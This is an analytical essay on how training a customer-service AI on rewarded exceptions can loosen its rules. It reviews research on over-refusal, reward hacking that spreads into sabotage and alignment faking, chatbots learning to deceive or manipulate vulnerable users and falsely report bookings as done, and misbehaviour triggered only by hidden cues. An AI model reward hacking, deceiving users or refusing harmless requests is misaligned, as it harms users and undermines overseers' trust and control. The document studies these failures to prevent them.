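Training divides the credit among features according to how strongly each one registers in the model. If hospital stays registered twice as strongly as lateness (h equal to 2 instead of 1), the same training would leave the customer who gave no reason at 14%. If they registered half as strongly as lateness, the figure would be 86%. A real message has many more features that could receive some of the credit, such as its length, its politeness or the mention of a first order.

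More informative feedback might narrow this down. DiSorbo and colleagues, whose survey found models stricter than people, also fine-tuned two of the models on people's decisions about exceptions. This is direct evidence about exceptions, though the models learned by imitating people's answers, not from ratings. One version of the training used only "yes" or "no", and the other included people's explanations. The figures below are the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's refusal rate and people's.

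| Model | Before training | Trained on yes or no | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 |

For GPT-4o, 50 explanations per scenario worked better than 303 bare yes-or-no answers, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of scenarios. For Gemini, the bare answers worked slightly better, so an explanation is evidently not always necessary. But the yes-or-no answers included refusals as well as approvals, at several degrees of rule-breaking, while five-star ratings on granted refunds cover only approvals. A model can learn which feature matters from the contrast between refusals and approvals, even if nobody states it.

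### Adding refused near-miss cases

To add the same contrast to the two-weight assistant, suppose the training data now pairs each granted hospital refund with one correctly refused late request that gives no reason. Each refusal leaves w_hosp unchanged and lowers w_late by ηq, where q is the current chance that the assistant pays a customer who gives no reason.

At the start this barely helps. The assistant already refuses 95% of these customers, so a refusal lowers the shared weight by only 0.05η, while a hospital refund raises it by 0.95η. Refusals have a larger effect only once the assistant starts granting more no-reason refunds. With small steps, the share of no-reason requests it grants climbs to about 22%, at which point it grants 78% of hospital requests. The no-reason share then falls to about 7% by the time the hospital share reaches 95%. The final weights are roughly −2.6 for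 lateness and 5.6 for hospital, which is close to the exact exception. But a shop that released new checkpoints every few hours could release one of the laxer intermediate versions to customers.

This also suggests why many routine refusals may offer less protection than expected. Once a model handles them correctly, their gap G is close to zero and they hardly affect the weights. Ren describes a similar sequence in small classifiers trained on examples whose labels disagreed with those of similar examples. The classifier's answer to such an example first moved towards the label of the similar examples. As the classifier learned those well, their influence faded, and its answer moved towards the example's own label. A justified exception is such an example, since most requests that resemble it call for a refusal.

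The refused cases also have to be close ones. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe images using pairs of good and bad descriptions. Bad descriptions that the model was very unlikely to produce taught it little and could still disrupt training. Zhang and colleagues gave a bad description less weight the less likely the model was to write it, and their model scored 142.6 on a standard captioning measure, against 136.9 with ordinary preference training. By analogy, a refused request from day 33 should teach the refund assistant more than a refused request from three years after purchase.

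The ratings will not supply these examples, so someone at the shop has to decide which refusals were right and add them to the training data.

A more thorough remedy is to change K before teaching the exception. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* on over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to reject harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process". As in the refund example, training teaches an unusual response to one group of messages, and the response spreads to a group that resembles it. Here, though, the spillover is in the opposite direction, towards strictness, and it comes from imitation training instead of ratings.

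Lu and colleagues first trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As the models learned to refuse harmful requests, they also refused more harmless ones, and by the end they refused over 20% of them. K between the two groups was high from the start and stayed fairly stable, so ordinary training did not separate them.

The remedy was a short stage of contrastive training before the safety training, using 500 harmful requests and 250 that only sounded harmful. It pulled together the representations of requests from the same group at a middle layer of the model and pushed apart those of requests from different groups. The later layers stayed frozen. Lu and colleagues offer a proof that this must lower K, but one step is invalid because it derives an upper bound from an inequality that gives a lower bound. Their measurements are better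 support, since K between harmful and merely harmful-sounding requests was substantially lower after the extra stage, while K between other pairs of groups changed little.

The next table compares this with adding the harmless requests to the ordinary training data. The first three columns of figures show the share of harmless requests answered on OR-Bench, a test of 1,319 such requests. The last column shows the share of harmful requests handled safely, without and with the extra stage.

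| Model | Safety training only | Harmless requests added | Contrastive stage first | Safe on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% → 94% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% → 91% |

Adding near-miss cases to the data worked well in the two-weight assistant but helped only one of the three models here. One likely reason is that the two-weight calculation had one refused near-miss case for every exception, whereas Lu and colleagues had at most 250 harmless-sounding requests for 1,000 harmful ones. Another likely reason is that extra examples only counteract the spillover after it has started, while the contrastive stage strengthens the distinguishing feature beforehand, much like raising h from 1 to 2.

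The extra stage took less than a minute of computing time, compared with roughly 20 minutes for the safety training, but it had side effects. LLaMA's score on one science quiz fell from 45% to 39%, and a judging model rated the two larger models' answers better with the stage than without it only about 46% of the time. To use the method, a shop would need a list of accepted exceptions and a list of near misses. This would take a modest amount of work for exceptions the shop already knows about, but the method would not help with those it has not thought of.

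### From one update to thousands

Drift has to come from many small updates adding up. Ren approximates the total over one pass through the data by summing K times G for every training case, assuming A and K stay constant during the pass. The sum grows faster when its terms point in the same direction.

Suppose each update moves the near-miss score by 0.0003, too little to notice. If 10,000 updates all move it up, the score rises by 3, enough to raise the chance of a refund for the customer with no reason from 4.7% to 50%. If each update is equally likely to move the score up or down, most of the changes cancel. The variances of independent steps add, so after n steps of size d, the score is typically √n · d from where it started. For 10,000 updates that distance is 0.03, enough to move the customer's chance of a refund from 4.7% to perhaps 4.9%.

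Real feedback usually pushes the score in both directions, but a slight imbalance is enough to shift it over time. If 51% of n updates raise the score by d and 49% lower it by d, the imbalance moves the score by 0.02 · n · d, while chance moves it by about √n · d. The two effects are equal after 2,500 updates. After a million, the effect of the imbalance is twenty times that of chance. Bigger training batches don't remove the imbalance, because averaging cancels the random part and keeps whatever the updates have in common. At the refund desk, where ratings mostly favour paying, the imbalance could be much greater than 51 to 49.

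Growth does not stay proportional to n, because G shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain to pay hospital patients, which makes each update smaller. In the two-weight model, moving hospital refunds from 95% to 99% takes about three times as many examples as moving them from 5% to 95%. Once the assistant has fully learned an exception, more examples of it therefore add little spillover. But a shop that keeps meeting new kinds of hardship keeps supplying cases with a large gap, and all of them use the weight for lateness.

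### Where the approximation fails

In the two-weight model, K never changes, because the score is a plain sum of weights. In a language model, K depends on the weights and so changes with them. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that K stays nearly fixed in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and small steps. It also reports that, for language model fine-tuning, Ren and Sutherland confirmed only the weaker claim that the relative influence of one case on others remains roughly stable. In Ren's digit network too, the size of K changed a great deal during training, but the order of which digits most affected which others stayed much the same. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting which cases will move most than how far they will move.

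Long training can make the linear approximation less accurate. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on how far the weights can move from their starting point. Without a penalty for moving away, the limit grows in proportion to training time, so it eventually becomes too loose to be useful for a model that never stops learning. They also compared fine-tuned models with their linear approximations. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the KL divergence between the two was 0.21 without a penalty and 0.14 with a fairly strong one, at the same accuracy of about 80%. The model they measured had 125 million weights, which is small by current standards. For a system that gets a new checkpoint every few hours, values of K measured at launch may be a poor guide a few months later.

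Even brief training can depart from the linear approximation. If the approximation held, training on sentence A would change the loss on sentence B by as much as training on B changes the loss on A. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, tested this by fine-tuning models on one example at a time. The symmetry roughly held for a small image classifier but not for Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion weights. The asymmetry did not follow logic either. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", Phi-3 was no more likely to produce "A is bigger than C" than the reverse. It handled such relations much better when the same facts were in the prompt instead.

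They also found that an example's influence depended strongly on its words and only weakly on its meaning, and that it reached many unrelated sentences. If refund training behaves similarly, a hospital refund could affect requests with similar wording more than requests from other people with good excuses. For example, it could lead to a refund for a customer returning slippers bought for a hospital visit, whose message contains most of the same words but no reason for being late.

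## Do language models learn the exception or loosen the rule?

The learning formula predicts that rewarding an exception will change other answers, but it can't predict whether a large model will learn a narrow exception or a looser rule. Experiments have produced both results. Some models that learned to misbehave in one task went on to misbehave in unrelated ones, while others misbehaved only with certain users or on certain topics. Most of these experiments taught models faults, not justified exceptions, so they apply to the refund example only by analogy. Differences in what the models saw in training largely explain how far the change spread.

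### From beating tests to wider misconduct

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing the work the developers wanted to reward, for example by getting a program past its tests without solving the problem. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Anthropic let models learn this on coding exercises with exploitable tests. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, because training in one narrow fault produces others that were not in the training.

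Jose and Stastny built an open version of the experiment. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered so that correct solutions would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to get past the tests. By the end of training, which lasted only 24 steps, the models that discovered these tricks used them almost every time. The researchers also combined ten measures of misconduct, including deceiving users, cooperating with misuse and harming a colleague in a staged workplace scenario, into one score. The score rose as the models used the tricks more often, with no such rise in runs where the model never discovered them.

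In a second set of runs, which started from a specially prepared model, misconduct stopped rising once the model used the tricks every time. The training method compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so when every answer earns the same reward, the weights barely change. This fits the earlier calculation, in which once the assistant has fully learned an exception, it adds little further spillover.

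Ratings on hospital refunds would probably have less dramatic effects. Jose and Stastny think that the model's original training on human writing links cheating with misconduct in general, so learning to cheat makes other misconduct more likely. Refunding a hospital patient has no such link, but it may well be linked with leniency, or with treating rules as negotiable. The same process could then make the assistant less strict about discounts, exchanges and delivery charges. The coding experiments make this kind of spread plausible but don't measure it.

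### Habits that follow the wrong feature

A change can also spread to inputs that share an incidental feature with the training examples. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd habits of Tülu 3 to its training data. They could do this because the model's developer, the research institute Ai2, has published all of that data. About 11,000 of the roughly 940,000 examples teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. Around 250 of these correct false claims about inventions, in reply to questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?"

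The trained model also rejected true claims. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it. The 250 examples had taught it to respond to the form of the question, but a correction was justified only when the claim was false, so a true claim in the same form is a near-miss case.

Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different mixtures of examples. Removing false claims reduced the wrongful corrections, and so did adding true claims with correct answers. The model still rejected over 90% of false claims in every version, so it kept the intended behaviour. The model was trained by imitation, and correcting false claims is a standard behaviour rather than an exception, but adding true claims is closely parallel to adding refused near-miss cases to the refund assistant's data. Removing the whole set of 11,000 examples also reduced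 wrongful corrections, so the other examples of disagreement had evidently contributed, much as the bereavement refunds added to the effect of the hospital refunds in the two-weight model.

Other habits were triggered by even less relevant features. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in a single set of coding examples, and the model sometimes answered elaborately worded questions with unrequested computer code. Just 220 examples about its own identity led it to sometimes credit Ai2 with other companies' models. It had also learned to call a software tool it didn't have when a mathematics question contained a certain kind of formatting. That habit survived later reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even though the results it made up were often wrong.

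Commercial models show similar behaviour. Using an automated search for inappropriate behaviour, Murray and colleagues found that Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", said that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 13. Because the search looks for failures, it can't show how common they are in normal use. But the failures didn't depend on exact wording. When the researchers reworded each of the top prompts from their searches 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, the failure rate typically stayed in the tens of percent.

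If hospital patients tend to send the shop long, apologetic messages, the assistant could learn to refund anyone who writes that way. It would seem to have learned the exception until someone who hadn't been ill wrote such a message. It might also refuse a patient who wrote only "was in hospital, want refund".

### Misbehaviour with two users in a hundred

The clearest early evidence for narrow learning came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024). In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed personal problems with the chatbot, starting from 76,800 different situations. Users whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging harmful plans, while the rest,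 whose backgrounds suggested independence, rewarded sound advice.

Even when only 2% of users belonged to the vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans when talking to them and continued to advise everyone else properly. Other differences between the groups also worked as cues when the background didn't state that the user was gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users was no different from the original.

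A model that can single out 2% of users should also be able to single out hospital patients, but the shop's ratings may not train it to. The chatbot's misbehaviour stayed narrow because the other 98% of users rewarded the opposite behaviour, so the chatbot could earn the highest reward only by treating the two groups differently. The shop's ratings lack that contrast, because customers who are late without a reason like refunds as much as hospital patients do.

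Although only certain users received the misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found across their experiments that harmful behaviour learned on one topic consistently carried over to related topics, and often to quite different kinds of conversation. An assistant might similarly learn to be lenient only with patients, but be lenient with them about everything.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing general safety examples into every round of training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. Having a second model judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training often helped, but none of the four versions they compared was best throughout. In one setting, the filter changed the form of the misbehaviour. A booking assistant trained without a filter learned to say that failed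 bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

In some settings, the judge caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. A shop could have the same problem if it filters out ratings on plainly unjustified refunds. Ratings on refunds to people who mention "a difficult month" would pass the filter, and training on many of those could be enough to loosen the rule.

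Williams and colleagues also asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when that required misreading the user's situation. A refund assistant that had learned to favor paying might similarly cite a medical excuse that the customer's message barely supports. Its written reasons would suggest that it was applying the exception correctly, but they would be poor evidence of this.

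### Changes that appear only with a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would learn an artificial exception narrowly. They trained GPT-4o on recipes that were sound unless the dish contained fish, in which case they were harmful to eat. They then asked it questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. When 20% of the training recipes were harmful, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But its answers were misaligned 4.3% of the time when a user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

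The fault had spread well beyond cooking but still appeared only when the sea was involved. Similarly, the shop's assistant might learn from hospital refunds to be generous whenever a customer mentions a hospital, even in requests for discounts or free delivery. Tests with late customers who give no reason would miss this.

The next table compares the contrast that each experiment offered in training with how far the behaviour spread.

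| Experiment | Behaviour learned | Contrasting cases in training | Where it appeared later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny | Tricks to pass tests | None | Unrelated tasks |
| Murray and colleagues | Correcting false claims | Too few true claims | True claims in the same form |
| Williams and colleagues | Encouraging harmful plans | 98% of users rewarded good advice | Only with the vulnerable users |
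| Dubiński and colleagues | Harmful fish recipes | 70–90% sound recipes without fish | Fish and sea topics, even outside cooking |

The trained behavior spread less widely in experiments where training included more contrasting examples. This comparison alone would be weak evidence because the experiments differ in many other ways, but Murray and colleagues varied the number of contrasting examples directly and got the same result. The refund ratings are more like the first row of the table than the third.

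A model can seem to have learned only a narrow exception if the tests leave out the cue that triggers the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat and programs with undisclosed security flaws. Even when the flawed programs made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions. The figure was 25% when it was told to put its answers into a code template, and cutting the share of flawed programs to 20% reduced this only to 22%. Diluting the flawed programs had therefore reduced misaligned answers to ordinary questions much more than misaligned answers given in the template.

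Later training on good examples had a larger effect. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, a model trained on the flawed programs gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the template, still about ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues report that in Anthropic's experiment with coding exercises, later safety training removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

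Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training both shifts a model's general tendencies and ties behaviour to particular features of the context. Remedies reduce the general shift but may leave behaviour tied to those features. In the two-weight assistant, the weight for lateness corresponds to the general tendency and the weight for hospital stays to the behaviour tied to a particular feature. If so, a model can learn the exception and loosen the rule in the same update, and the practical question is how much of each it does.

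### Good behaviour can be narrow too

A shop that notices its assistant becoming lax might train it on correct refusals, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the effect could be narrower than the shop hopes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 faced fictional dilemmas and could reach its goal through serious misconduct, which it did 22% of the time. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the assistant always declined to misbehave, the rate fell only to 15%.

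The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers also included explicit reasoning about ethics. Training directly on such scenarios still didn't reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and it scored near zero for misconduct in the best-known scenario, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

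Another set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice, looked less like the test but generalised better. Three million tokens of these examples reduced misconduct on the dilemma test to about 1%, the same as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and gave the best overall result in the audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. The misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

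Even a model's existing good behaviour can depend on small details. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. More generally, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These studies can't establish that laxity spreads and strictness doesn't, because they used different models, tests and training methods, and Kutasov and colleagues did get good behaviour to spread when the examples explained it. Their results suggest that a refusal teaches more when it gives the reason, as in "We can't refund this because it is past 30 days and nothing prevented you from returning it", than when it only says "Sorry, no." DiSorbo and colleagues' training on exceptions supports this only in part, since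 explanations worked better than bare answers for just one of their two models.

### Permission in the training prompt

Another way to limit spread, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the unusual behaviour is allowed. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form. A developer has training examples that teach something useful together with a fault, such as programs that pass the given test but fail on other inputs. The developer leaves each program unchanged and adds an instruction to the prompt asking for that kind of program. After training, users get the model without the instruction.

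Under the learning formula, this could work because a model that receives the instruction is already more likely to write such a program. The gap that drives each update is therefore smaller, and less of the change reaches prompts without the instruction. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the fault before training usually gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, none of the instructions drew out the fault before training, yet they still reduced it afterward, so the gap can't be the whole explanation.

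One of their experiments comes close to a justified exception. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on conversations in which users proposed correct solutions to arithmetic problems. The assistant praised each user, said the solution was correct and then worked through it. Agreeing was always justified in the training data, but the trained model became more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Like the five-star ratings, the training data contained no contrasting cases.

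Stating in the training prompts that the user was correct mostly reduced this effect, but small changes in wording mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

The instruction also has to name the right feature. In another experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores in the training data, so the model learned to score such reviews too generously. Telling it during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance largely prevented this. Vaguer instructions worked less well, and instructions that named an unrelated concept worked much worse. By analogy, a note on a refund should say "approved because the customer was in hospital" rather than just "approved".

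These experiments trained models by imitation, but inoculation has also worked when models are trained with rewards. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's coding experiment, and the company has begun using it to train Claude. Jose and Stastny told their models in the prompt that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour "in this case". The models still learned to reward hack, but they scored about the same for other misconduct as models that had never learned to. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit on the models they tested, so the technique does not work reliably across models.

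### Would an authorised refund spread less?

These results suggest that the shop should attach an approval note to each justified refund before the assistant learns from it. The two-weight assistant can show what might happen. Suppose it gains a third weight, w_appr, for requests that carry such a note:

P(grant) = σ(w_late + h · w_hosp + a · w_appr),

where a is 1 if there is a note and 0 otherwise. As before, w_late starts at −3 and w_hosp at 0, and the shop rewards only hospital refunds until the assistant grants 95% of the rewarded kind. The assistant might have no prior habit of following notes, so that w_appr starts at 0. Or it might already follow them most of the time, with w_appr starting at 4.

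| Training | No reason, no note | Hospital, no note | No reason, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds without notes | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Notes, no prior habit | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| Notes, already followed | 9% | 16% | 91% |

(The top row assumes that notes have no effect on an assistant that has never learned to use them.)

The note works best when the assistant already follows it, because the assistant then has little left to learn. The customer who gives no reason remains almost as unlikely to get a refund as before training. But the assistant has hardly learned the hospital exception either. It mostly follows the note, and patients without one get a refund only 16% of the time. The shop may want this, since its staff would keep control over exceptions, but the note then needs protection, because anyone who can add one can get a refund.

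Dubiński and colleagues found a similar residue in real models. They used training data in which users asked for flawed programs for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. This is the closest test of an authorised exception, because the request makes the unusual answer appropriate. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question was framed as class material "for legitimate purposes only". A control model trained on sound programs stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt, so the framing alone did not cause the misaligned answers. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

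The authorisation had thus prevented most of the general spread, but its wording could become a cue for misbehaviour. Sometimes even wording with the opposite meaning has this effect. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to take on a harmful persona, with an inoculation prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models almost never used the persona without the prompt but used it nearly every time with it. The models also used it at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left only a narrow trigger, so these findings are more a warning of what can happen than a prediction. The shop should at least check how its assistant treats a message saying that a refund has *not* been approved.

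A system that learns from ratings on its own answers may be less likely to extend an exception to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions when an instruction asked for them. When unrelated questions came with the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of them if it had learned from its own answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. The rate was also lower when the training data included written reasoning. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the training instruction was 3.1% with the reasoning, 6.3% with the reasoning removed from the same answers, and 18.4% in an earlier experiment without any reasoning.

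The approval probably has to be present in each case. Jose and Stastny tried giving it in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to defend this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to reward hack, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct across runs, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Similar documents did work when they introduced a link the model didn't already have, between reward hacking and a particular style of moral reasoning. Hospital refunds have no strong prior link with misconduct, so a general explanation of the shop's refund policy might work better than the documents about hacking, though none of these studies tested such a case.

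Labelling may also help less with refunds than with faults. When a model learns to write flawed programs, the label supplies an innocent explanation that the example otherwise lacks, but a hospital refund is already explained in the customer's message. A general approval note, like the ratings, doesn't teach the assistant to rely on that explanation. A note that names the hospital stay might, especially if the shop also includes examples of refused requests from customers who gave no reason.

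It also matters where the note comes from and when it is added. If it appears in the conversation, customers can write their own, as the customer in the enterprise-agent test did, so the shop would have to supply it through a channel that customers can't edit. Supplying it before the assistant replies would also be safer. Anthropic tried adding permission afterwards, by rewriting the prompts of finished coding sessions and then training a model to imitate them, but Dubiński and colleagues report that this did not prevent the wider misalignment. Wichers and colleagues did get good results from instructions added to existing examples, so late labels can work. But a shop that marks the refund as authorised only after receiving the five-star rating would be relying on the less dependable version of the method.

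## How many exceptions can a rule take before learners abandon it?

If training can teach an exception and loosen the rule at the same time, a shop would want to know how many exceptions it can grant before the system abandons the rule. The linguist Charles Yang has proposed an exact limit for a similar problem, children learning the rules of their language. Under Yang's Tolerance Principle, learners keep a rule that could apply to N kinds of item if no more than N/ln N of them are exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. Research on this limit concerns grammar and simple patterns, not ratings, so it applies to refunds only by analogy.

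The English past tense is the standard example. Schuler, Yang and Newport, in *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, report that a large collection of speech to children contains 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 are irregular. The limit for that many verbs is about 147 exceptions, so children should learn "add -ed" as a rule, and they do, even saying "goed". The same collection has eight verbs that end in -ing, and only three follow the pattern of "sing" and "sang". The other five are exceptions, which is more than the limit of 3.8, and children almost never extend the pattern to new verbs.

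Under the principle, each irregular item counts as one exception however often it is repeated, so a learner who hears "went" a thousand times has still met only one exception. The principle is also all-or-nothing, so a learner with too many exceptions memorises each item separately and has no rule for new ones.

| Kinds of item (N) | Exceptions tolerated (N/ln N) | Share of N |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.1 | 46% |
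| 16 | 5.8 | 36% |
| 100 | 21.7 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 145 | 14.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,086 | 10.9% |

Because the tolerated share shrinks as N grows, a child can lose a rule by learning more words. *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle* (Yang, 2018) gives the example of verbs used like "give" in "give them a book". Of the 40 most frequent verbs with a suitable meaning, 10 don't allow this construction, just under the limit of 10.8, so young children treat it as a general rule and say things like "I said them no". Of the 50 most frequent, 16 don't allow it, more than the limit of 12.8, so older children should give up the rule.

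### Where the limit comes from

Yang's *The Tipping Point* (2016) derives the limit from the time it takes to find the right form of a word. A learner with a rule checks a list of exceptions, most frequent first, and applies the rule only after reaching the end. Each check takes one step, so with e exceptions, a regular word always takes e steps. A learner without a rule keeps all N words on a single list, also ordered by frequency. Yang conjectures that learners settle on whichever arrangement is faster on average.

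Yang assumes that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The word in place i then has probability 1/(i · H_N), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Finding it takes i steps, so every word adds 1/H_N to the average, and the full list takes N/H_N steps. If the exceptions are scattered at random among the words, the rule takes

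T(N, e) = (e/N) · (e/H_e) + (1 − e/N) · e

steps on average. The first term covers the exceptions and the second the regular words. The rule is worth having as long as this is less than N/H_N. For large N, H_N is close to ln N, and the two times are roughly equal when e is N/ln N.

For 16 words, searching the full list takes 4.73 steps on average. Using a rule takes 4.12 steps with five exceptions, 4.67 with six and 5.12 with seven. By the full calculation, a rule can therefore have up to six exceptions, while the short formula allows only five. In *Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle*, Alves (2022) notes that the short formula should in theory work only for large N.

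The derivation also depends heavily on Zipf's law. If all words were equally common, searching the full list would take (N + 1)/2 steps on average, and a rule with any number of exceptions would be faster as long as at least one word followed it. Yang acknowledges that the assumptions never hold exactly and finds the formula's success puzzling.

### Infants, children and adults

Shi and Emond (2023), in *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, tested the limit on 48 infants aged 14 months. The infants heard 16 sentences in Russian, which none of them was learning. For one group, 11 of the sentences had a second version in which two words swapped places, and five did not. For the other group, the numbers were ten and six. Both groups then heard new sentences, some with the same swap and some with a different one. Infants who have learned a pattern tend to look longer when they hear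 an unfamiliar one. The group with five exceptions looked 2.3 seconds longer on average when they heard the different swap, but the group with six looked only 0.5 seconds longer, which could easily be chance.

Most sentences followed the pattern in both groups, so infants who went with the majority should have learned it in both. When Shi and Emond added three earlier experiments with other proportions of exceptions, a single step at the limit fitted the results better than a steady decline. But the step explained only about 7% of the variation between infants, against 3% for the decline. The two new groups' results were also only about twice as likely if the groups differed as if they didn't. The infants also heard every sentence equally often, and in that case Yang's search times would favor the rule in both groups. The experiment therefore modestly supports the formula but not the explanation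 behind it.

Schuler and colleagues found a sharper divide in 15 children with an average age of seven and a half. The children learned nine invented nouns, some of which shared a plural ending while each of the others had its own. They then formed the plurals of new nouns. Twenty adults did the same task.

| | Four exceptions | Six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals heard with the shared ending | 75% | 58.3% |
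| Children's use of it on new nouns | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults' use of it on new nouns | 65.0% | 51.7% |

The adults used the ending roughly as often as they had heard it, and their two results did not differ significantly. The children with six exceptions mostly added no ending or picked one apparently at random. They had no rule, rather than the opposite rule. If a refund assistant lost its deadline rule in this way, it would treat new kinds of request erratically, and the shop might not recognise this as leniency.

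Adults also seem to respond to variety. Pankratz, Culbertson and Kirby (2025), in *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It*, taught 100 adults two plural endings. One group saw both endings equally often, but one ending appeared with eight nouns and the other with four. The first ending therefore had four exceptions among 12 nouns, within the limit of 4.8, so Yang's formula predicts that learners would use it for every new noun. The adults instead used both endings about as often as they had seen them, with a slight preference for the one that had appeared with more rare nouns. The other group showed the same slight preference, although each of its endings had four nouns and neither was within the limit.

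### Small language models

A neural network might behave like the children or like the adults. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) trained many copies of BabyBERTa, a small language model, from scratch on data with different shares of exceptions. In the first experiment, each sentence consisted of three nonsense words, then the same three words in a different order. Regular sentences swapped the first two words, and exceptions swapped the last two. The researchers then tested each model on new words to see whether it assigned a higher probability to the regular order than to an order it had never seen.

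Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose. Friedman and colleagues found no significant sudden drop at the N/ln N limit in any of six sets of models, and accuracy was often high well beyond it. But the test compared the rule with an unseen pattern, so a model could pass without preferring the rule to its exceptions. In the second experiment, which removed this problem, models read strings of 16 ones and zeros, most of which started with a one, and had to prefer a string starting with a one to an otherwise identical string starting with a zero. Accuracy again declined gradually, with no significant drop at the limit.

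Repetition mattered too, contrary to the principle. In the first experiment, models given four passes through 4,000 sentences learned nothing, even without exceptions, while models given ten passes learned a good deal. The ten-pass models did about as well as models given four passes through 10,000 sentences, which is the same amount of training. But the extra passes repeated the regular sentences as well as the exceptions, so they don't show what happens when only the exceptions recur, which is closer to a shop's stream of five-star refunds.

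The type of model probably also matters. In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) trained two small models to answer questions about stories, with some of the training answers deliberately wrong. The model built from simulated quantum circuits mostly followed the underlying rule until about 40% of those answers were wrong. The other, a conventional neural network, showed no clear trend.

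### Storing an exception without bending the rule

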